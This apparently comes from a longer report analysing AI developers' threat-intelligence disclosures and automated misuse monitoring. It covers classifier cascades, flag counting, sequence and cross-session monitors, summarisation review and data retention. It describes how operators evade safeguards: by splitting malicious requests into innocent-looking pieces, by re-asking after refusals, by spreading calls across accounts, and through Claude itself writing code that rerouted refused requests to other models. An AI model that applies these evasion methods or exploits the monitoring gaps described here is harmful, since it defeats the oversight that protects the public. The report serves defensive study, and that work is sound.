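The operator of the virus researchers' platform returned within days of Anthropic's bans and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that rerouted sensitive requests to other companies' models, because the developers presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

Banned operators may also change how they work. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian marketing operation that OpenAI had first exposed in October 2024. The operators now generated far fewer images. VIGINUM, a French government agency, found that their use of AI images had fallen drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on them. They turned to short videos instead, using ChatGPT to write scripts and sometimes prompts for another company's video generator.

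The new material did little better. By August 2025, the main X account for the operation's African news brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. A related YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views per video, but OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the videos.

A ban by one company doesn't stop an operator from using another company's model. The Kenyan operator had already returned to ChatGPT when OpenAI alerted Anthropic, which then found the same kind of work on Claude. After reading Anthropic's 2025 report on a service with over 100 fake personas, OpenAI linked the service to an actor whose operation it had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z", which is good evidence that publishing cases helps other developers.

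Some operators no longer need the account by the time the developer bans it. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. As with the Malian surveillance platform, a ban could stop further help, but the operators could keep what Claude had already written.

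Developers often respond to a case by building detection around the operator's behavioural signature. Anthropic did this for the Bangladeshi fake-news operation because it expected the operator to open new accounts. It has not published how often it catches operators this way.

No developer has published the share of banned operators who return, and it can't be calculated from the known cases because the best-disguised returns are the least likely to be counted. Suppose a company bans 100 operators, 30 come back, and it recognises ten of them. Its records would show a return rate of 10%, with the other 20 listed as new operators or not noticed at all.

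### Missing figures

The developers publish only selected cases and don't estimate how many campaigns they missed. A company that found 50 operations could have caught nearly all that existed or only a small fraction.

Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than its other models. There is some evidence that the safeguards may be keeping attackers away. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities, and a bird flu researcher worked only with Anthropic's weaker, less protected models. But the report would not include attackers who got past both the safeguards and the monitoring.

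The reports also don't cover wrongful bans. In its weapons cases, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to the actor. In one case, it linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team building software for armed drones. Eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work, and Anthropic presumably banned all nine.

That is easy to defend if the same people controlled all nine, but not if Anthropic linked some of them by mistake. The reports don't include the number of bans that users appealed or the number that the company reversed.

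### The view from one company

A developer mainly sees what passes through its own models. OpenAI found that a Chinese-language phishing group was researching how to automate its work with DeepSeek's model, possibly by scanning the web for targets and writing an email tailored to each one. OpenAI could not determine whether the group went ahead. If it did, OpenAI saw the requests people typed into ChatGPT but not the automated part, which ran elsewhere. Anthropic reported that a Chinese military researcher likewise connected software built with Claude to a separate model on an internal network.

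Developers also depend on what operators tell the model. Some of the ShinyHunters extortionists claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and the Russian drone team claimed to have government funding. Anthropic presents both as claims and could not verify the funding. Criminals and contractors both exaggerate, whether to frighten victims or to impress clients, so a statement in a private chat isn't necessarily more reliable than one in public.

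### Commercial and political interests

The developers also have a stake in how readers interpret the cases, most clearly in OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations. The report covers accounts on X that accused OpenAI of letting users' data leak, as well as the posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI was therefore investigating attacks on itself and on an industry it depends on.

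OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale but argued that it was still concerning. It called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A few little-read posts are not nearly enough evidence for such broad claims.

OpenAI acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate and that the operators were exploiting existing worries. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that complaints about electricity bills are Chinese propaganda. OpenAI also said the claims about leaked data were "entirely false", which may well be true but is hard for outsiders to check.

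Anthropic's report also supports measures that the company favours, such as checking who uses its biology models and storing some of their data. The biology cases are evidence for these measures, but Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the institutions, countries and techniques involved. It had reason to withhold these details, since the people were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, but outsiders can't check whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough.

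However, the parts of the reports that embarrass the companies are more credible, because the companies had little to gain from including them. Anthropic admits that Claude refused to write one Chinese police report, then complied when the user asked again. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the job into smaller pieces.

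### What outsiders have confirmed

Critics of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report complained that nobody else could check it. Some of the later cases have more outside support.

The best example is the Russian espionage group GTG-20006. Anthropic found that the group had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and had used this access to redirect guests to its own servers and offer them malware. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published on 31 July 2026, describes similar attacks on hospitality networks worldwide, which Microsoft had been observing since early May. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft also saw AI-assisted operations by the group as early as February.

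Microsoft's report strongly supports the claim that the attacks happened, because Microsoft had its own evidence. It supports the attribution less strongly, because the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently. Anthropic published six weeks after Microsoft and wrote only that its attribution was consistent with public reporting.

Security companies also disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. Microsoft attributed the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Foreign Intelligence Service. ReliaQuest had described part of the activity on 23 July, and CPO Magazine reports that the company linked a similar campaign to APT28, the military intelligence group behind PROMPTSTEAL. Microsoft believes the two groups use similar tactics but work independently. The evidence for Russian state involvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for which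 agency was responsible.

Journalists' reporting supports a second case. In February 2023, the investigative network Forbidden Stories used a company brochure from leaked Colombian military files to describe a surveillance product made by S2T. Three years later, Anthropic saw an S2T-linked account using Claude to build something that closely resembles that product.

The brochure makes Anthropic's identification more plausible, since the journalists obtained it from a separate source long before the Claude account became known. But a brochure is sales material, and other surveillance companies may offer similar products. The brochure also advertised infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into people's devices, but Anthropic could not confirm that anyone had done either.

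OpenAI has sometimes matched users' claims with public records. The Chinese law-enforcement user told ChatGPT that colleagues had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in October 2023, and OpenAI found an X account posting an obituary at the time. The user could have learned about the hoax from the news, so these records are better evidence that it happened than of who was behind it. In the "False Witness" case, the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the same scam.

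Outside research has also led a developer to correct a rating. OpenAI originally placed "Stop News" in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the sites to add their own content. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category Two and explained why. The researchers could check the partnerships because the websites were public, but nobody outside Anthropic could check its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002.

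### Three views of what has changed

The three developers emphasise different things. In October 2025, OpenAI mostly saw people using AI to speed up their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. In September 2026, Anthropic stressed that models now do much of the work that once required a skilled team. Google's 2026 reports put more emphasis on industrial scale, such as APT45's thousands of repetitive prompts and software for registering accounts automatically.

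All three can be true of the same operation. An intruder might use an old method, such as stolen passwords, but have an agent try them on 40 companies at once. Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that the attacks are mostly familiar, and writes that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. That statement fits GTG-50029 less well, because the hacktivist in that case got in mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used website software. The flaw, which worked on at least four sites, was new even if the general method wasn't.

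The companies differ more in how they judge a model's contribution. OpenAI looks for new abilities, while Anthropic looks for gains in speed, scale and depth. Suppose a beginner uses a model to do in three hours what would have taken three months to learn from public manuals. By OpenAI's test the model added nothing new, but by Anthropic's it made a large difference. Anthropic's test is more useful for estimating how many attacks to expect, and OpenAI's is better for deciding whether defenders face a new kind of attack.

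Some of the difference comes from the dates and the products. OpenAI made its assessment almost a year before Anthropic's, and its cases mostly involved ChatGPT accounts, while many of the intruders in Anthropic's cases used agents. The date doesn't explain everything, though, because in August 2026 OpenAI was still describing AI as a "supporting tool" in the International Burke Institute operation. Anthropic describes several of its influence cases in much the same way, with people adding Claude to an editorial process they were already running.

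The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about hacking. In the first of OpenAI's October 2025 cyber cases, the attackers got code from ChatGPT and probably used it elsewhere. OpenAI found that its models had not run any of the attackers' tools. Such cases are weak evidence against Anthropic's view, because they don't involve an agent working inside a victim's network. But most of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's own study had also used Claude to develop malware, and far fewer had used it to move through a network. OpenAI's description may fit the typical attacker, even if Anthropic is right about the most automated ones.

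## Automated monitoring and what tests of it show

A developer's software usually has to detect attackers before any person does, whether they only want help with code or leave an agent working inside a victim's network. Developers reveal little about how they detect particular operators, but some have published tests of their monitoring methods, and outside researchers have run their own tests.

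### Why nobody reads everything

One customer's dating apps, in GTG-15001, accounted for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. At 20 seconds each, reading them would take about 13,100 hours, or about 164 people working full time for those two weeks. Reviewing the exchanges from the busiest day of Alibaba's distillation campaign would have taken about 2,000 people a full shift. Reading everything would also expose the private messages of at least 25,000 app users, who were the victims, to strangers.

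Developers therefore narrow the traffic down in stages. The order varies, and no company has published its full system, but the main steps look like this.

| Step | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | Every call | Abuse that looks ordinary in a single call |
| Stronger classifier | Calls that the cheap check flags | Anything the cheap check let through |
| Grouping | All the calls of one account or organisation | Accounts that nobody has linked |
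| Summaries | Many sessions from one account | Details that the summary leaves out |
| Human investigator | The summary and a selection of calls | What the customer did with the replies |

The first check uses little computation. It may be a small classifier or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its reply. Only doubtful calls go on to a stronger classifier, often a language model that reads the request and the reply together. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a simple first layer rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones for more intensive computation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations.

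The stronger classifier can block a reply immediately, but finding a campaign takes the later steps, because hundreds of calls may look suspicious only when viewed together. The developer can group calls by account, and accounts by organisation if they share details such as a payment card or network address. A language model then summarises an account's activity. An investigator reads the summary, checks it against some of the calls and decides what to do about the account.

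### False alarms in 100 million calls

Suppose a developer handles 100 million calls, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It flags 950 abusive calls and about 100,000 innocent ones, so an investigator would read about 106 flagged calls for each abusive one. Innocent calls are so much more common that even a tiny error rate produces mostly false alarms.

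A second classifier greatly reduces false positives. If it also catches 95% of the abuse that reaches it and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent calls, about 900 abusive calls and 1,000 innocent ones remain flagged. The combined system is then right about nearly half of the calls it flags, but misses about 50 more abusive calls.

Counting flags per account can help even more. If every account makes 200 calls, the traffic comes from 500,000 accounts. The first classifier flags 0.1% of an honest account's calls, an average of 0.2 flags per account. If it flags 10% of a misusing account's calls, that account averages 20 flags, and the 950 correct flags would come from about 48 such accounts. An investigator who opened only the accounts with five or more flags would find nearly all of those 48 and, on average, about one honest account.

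This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one false alarm on an account does not make another more likely. Errors in automated traffic are often not independent, because a pipeline sends the same instruction repeatedly. If the garden shop sells rat poison, a classifier that wrongly flags one product description may flag all the similar ones.

In an extreme case, the classifier might flag every call from one honest account in 1,000 and none from the rest. The false-alarm rate would still be 0.1% of calls, but 500 honest accounts would have 200 flags each, ten times as many as the typical abusive account, and would go to the top of the investigator's list.

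Missed abuse can cluster in the same way. The dating apps' calls mostly looked like innocent role play, so a classifier that missed one would probably have missed the others. Counting flags also works only if each account makes enough calls. If a reseller spreads an abuser's 200 calls over 100 accounts, each account averages 0.2 flags, the same as an honest customer with 200 calls. The developer has to link the accounts before the count is useful.

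### A month on live traffic

The most detailed public figures for the first two steps come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores each exchange while Claude is replying. If the score is high enough, a classifier built on a small Claude model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

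From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, 100 million calls would lead to about 5.5 million second checks and 50,000 flags. The paper doesn't report how many flagged requests were dangerous, so the number of false alarms is unknown, but they can't have exceeded 0.05% of the traffic.

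Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for Anthropic's first such system, but the two figures measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 0.38% as the increase in refusals across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations. In the newer paper's comparison on production traffic, the previous generation refused 0.073% of requests, and two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer than the final one.

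The reduction in cost is much clearer. The first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The new one uses 3.5% of the computing power the previous generation of classifiers needed, which matters because the check has to run on every call.

The researchers also paid people to try to defeat the system. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which worked on more than five of the questions, but no technique that worked on all eight.

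That is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to show that this design is harder to break than the previous two-stage version. At the rate testers broke that version, they would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. Experts outside the paid programme did find techniques that worked against the earlier version across all the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

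The study found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. This is some evidence that developers can reduce the overlap in errors by using checks that work in different ways, though they can't treat the errors as fully independent.

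These results say little about abuse like the French article network's, whose individual requests had nothing to do with weapons.

A test of a classifier's accuracy covers only the traffic that the classifier processes, so it would not reveal that other traffic bypassed it. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

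### What refusals catch

A model's refusals are another check on individual requests, and they have worked best against people who were open about what they wanted. In the hacking cases it described in October 2025, OpenAI found that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". One group of Russian-speaking criminals asked ChatGPT directly for malicious software and, when it refused, asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code instead.

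The Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's September 2026 report also got further by splitting up the work. One person's requests can't establish a general refusal rate, and both companies described people they had caught. Still, the pattern fits GTG-1002, whose operators also divided their work.

A refusal rarely ends an operation, as Anthropic found with the radio operator in Bangui. But a refused request can help an investigator, because it may be the only openly malicious request from an account that otherwise asks for ordinary things.

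### Monitors that read a sequence

A monitor needs to see more than one request to recognise work that someone has split up. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of an agent at work. In one group, a user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, each meant to look innocent.

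The researchers checked whether a monitor raised a flag and when it first did so. They gave credit for timing only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The table gives results for split requests with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, at settings that flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor did | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time |
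|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Read everything and judged the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| Read everything and judged the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picked out quotes from the history and judged those | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history clearly helped. The monitor without it still scored 78%, which is surprisingly high for requests designed to look innocent one at a time. In many transcripts, the agent did something plainly harmful well before the final request. That would have made detection easier, and a patient human operator might avoid doing it.

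Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. When the researchers accepted flags up to four messages early, the share counted as well timed rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Early flags matter if they stop the agent, because they may interrupt an honest customer who would never have taken a harmful step. A few messages make no difference when a flag only adds the account to an investigator's list for the next morning.

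A monitor designed for one kind of abuse can also be nearly useless against another. The researchers tested the same monitors on prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions that take over an honest user's agent. The monitor that judged the requests together scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The one that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985, because its judgment didn't depend on whether the harmful instruction came from the user or from an email.

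The 10% allowance for false alarms is much too high for real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of all requests, a rate 200 times lower, although one test counted requests and the other counted whole transcripts. About half of the main split-request transcripts were harmful, whereas real abuse is rare. Gemma also wrote the transcripts and imitated the agent's tools, so the test may be easier than monitoring real customers. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with other models as monitors, but they caution that good results don't show that a monitor can withstand deliberate evasion.

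In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) studied abuse that a user spreads over separate sessions, comparing three detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately. Of its flags, 96.2% were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the abuse. Another searched the user's whole history for the 20 most suspicious messages and caught 72.0%.

Their own detector, Magnet, uses expert-written checklists of the components each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which components the replies supplied, and the marks accumulate under the user's ID. Magnet flags the user once enough of any checklist is complete. It caught 75.0% of the abuse. The second detector did nearly as well without keeping a running checklist, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions.

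Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were right on Isak and Dressman's balanced test set. If half of the scenarios in that set were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch 36 of the 48 abusive accounts among the 500,000 hypothetical ones, but also flag about 18,000 honest customers. Magnet might flag fewer ordinary customers than this, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than normal use.

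The experiment covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an improvised fire bomb, and assumed that each attacker kept to one user ID. A reseller can break that assumption by spreading one customer over many accounts, so that no checklist fills up, or by putting many customers in one account, where harmless answers to unrelated people may add up to a complete checklist that no single person has. Marks in Magnet also never expire, so an honest security trainer can only look more suspicious the longer they use a model.

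### Summaries and the people who read them

Summaries are more open-ended than checklists, which cover only attacks that an expert has already thought of. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored a feature, launched in October 2024, that let Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, a business that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the overall pattern shows which it is.

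In Anthropic's system, Claude first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments). Claude then uses hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, to write a report on what the user has been doing. The report sorts any harmful activity by seriousness and cites specific interactions as evidence. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others, because Claude might have cited only those that fit its conclusion.

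Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether there was harm. If the same accuracy held for a report built on 300 interactions, about 12 of the summaries behind it would be too inaccurate for that judgment, which is another reason for a person to check the originals before banning anyone.

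Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the reports on whole accounts identified harmful users. They did not publish the numbers, but wrote that reviewers found the reports highly reliable. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions did not specifically cover such attempts. Apart from known testers, the worst misuse it had found was a limited amount of advertising spam, so it had not yet encountered anything like the campaigns of late 2025.

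An earlier Anthropic system, *Clio* (2024), summarised conversations from many users at once to show what people were using Claude for. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) outlines the process. A model extracts the main points of each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations and describes each group. It discards groups with few conversations or few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

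Discarding small groups protects people with unusual requests, but it could also hide an operation that ran through one account, as the French network did, if its articles formed a group of their own. Sumers and colleagues use Clio to look for patterns across many users and the account reports to examine individual users.

Privacy protections, like classifiers, can fail together. *Clio* acknowledges that personal information might get through several stages, especially if their failures are correlated. For example, if the first model doesn't recognise a name, the model that checks the result may miss it too. *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries.

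### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles abuse. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' study flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A toxicologist or a company that tests clients' defences may send requests that resemble abuse every day, and counting flags per account would make these customers look more suspicious the more they worked.

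A developer can respond by requiring more flags before anyone investigates, but it will then miss more abuse. The right balance depends on the harm. Many people would accept some wrongly blocked biology questions to stop one attempt to make a biological weapon, but the same error rate is much harder to justify for catching automated articles that hardly anyone reads.

The consequences for the customer also vary, from a blocked reply, which is a nuisance, to a ban, which can shut down a business that depends on the model. Human review falls between these, since it may clear the customer but means that a stranger reads their work. For dual-use requests, the reviewer often needs more personal information to find out who the customer is and correct the software's mistake. Knowing who the customer is isn't enough if someone else is using their stolen key.

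Pramod and colleagues found that monitors can raise false alarms even when an agent refuses to continue a harmful task. They made 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses to go on. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these transcripts with most of the models tested.

The researchers count those flags as mistakes because nothing harmful happened. That makes sense for a monitor that interrupts an agent, since a refusal leaves nothing to interrupt. An investigator looking for a persistent operator might want these cases. But a person could then come under suspicion for a single question that the model declined to answer, so a developer that uses refusals this way should at least look for other evidence before it acts.

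### Monitoring calls that nobody may read

Grouping, checklists and summaries all need a record of earlier calls, which zero data retention rules out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually.

Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models and their replies for 30 days, with exceptions for some organisations. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

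A 30-day retention period is long enough to cover a week-long intrusion. It is less suitable for a slow operation, such as an influence network that publishes for months, unless a flag during that period leads the developer to keep the relevant calls for longer.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't accept even this much retention, and both companies have proposed alternatives. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's design, called Private Safety Processing, keeps the content on the customer's machines or in storage that only the customer can unlock. Software looks for patterns across related calls and sends OpenAI the type and severity of a problem, but not what anyone wrote.

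Anthropic later announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of recent traffic. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the content. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use two of the newer models with zero data retention, so Anthropic can't compare their calls over time.

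Neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to publish a technical paper in September.

Alerting the customer works well if someone has stolen a bank's API key or one of its employees is misusing the model, because the bank knows what its staff should be doing and has every reason to stop the abuse. It would work badly with a customer like the French advertising agency or the dating-app studio, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Anthropic developed its system with large, established companies, which lowers this risk but also means the design is of little use against the operators in its own threat reports.

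Under OpenAI's version, the company could still act against a dishonest customer, but it would have to do so without reading the calls. It could also accuse an honest customer on the same limited evidence. OpenAI says customers can investigate an alert in their own records and share relevant information if they want to appeal. A law firm might then have to choose between losing access to the model and handing over confidential material it had paid to keep private.
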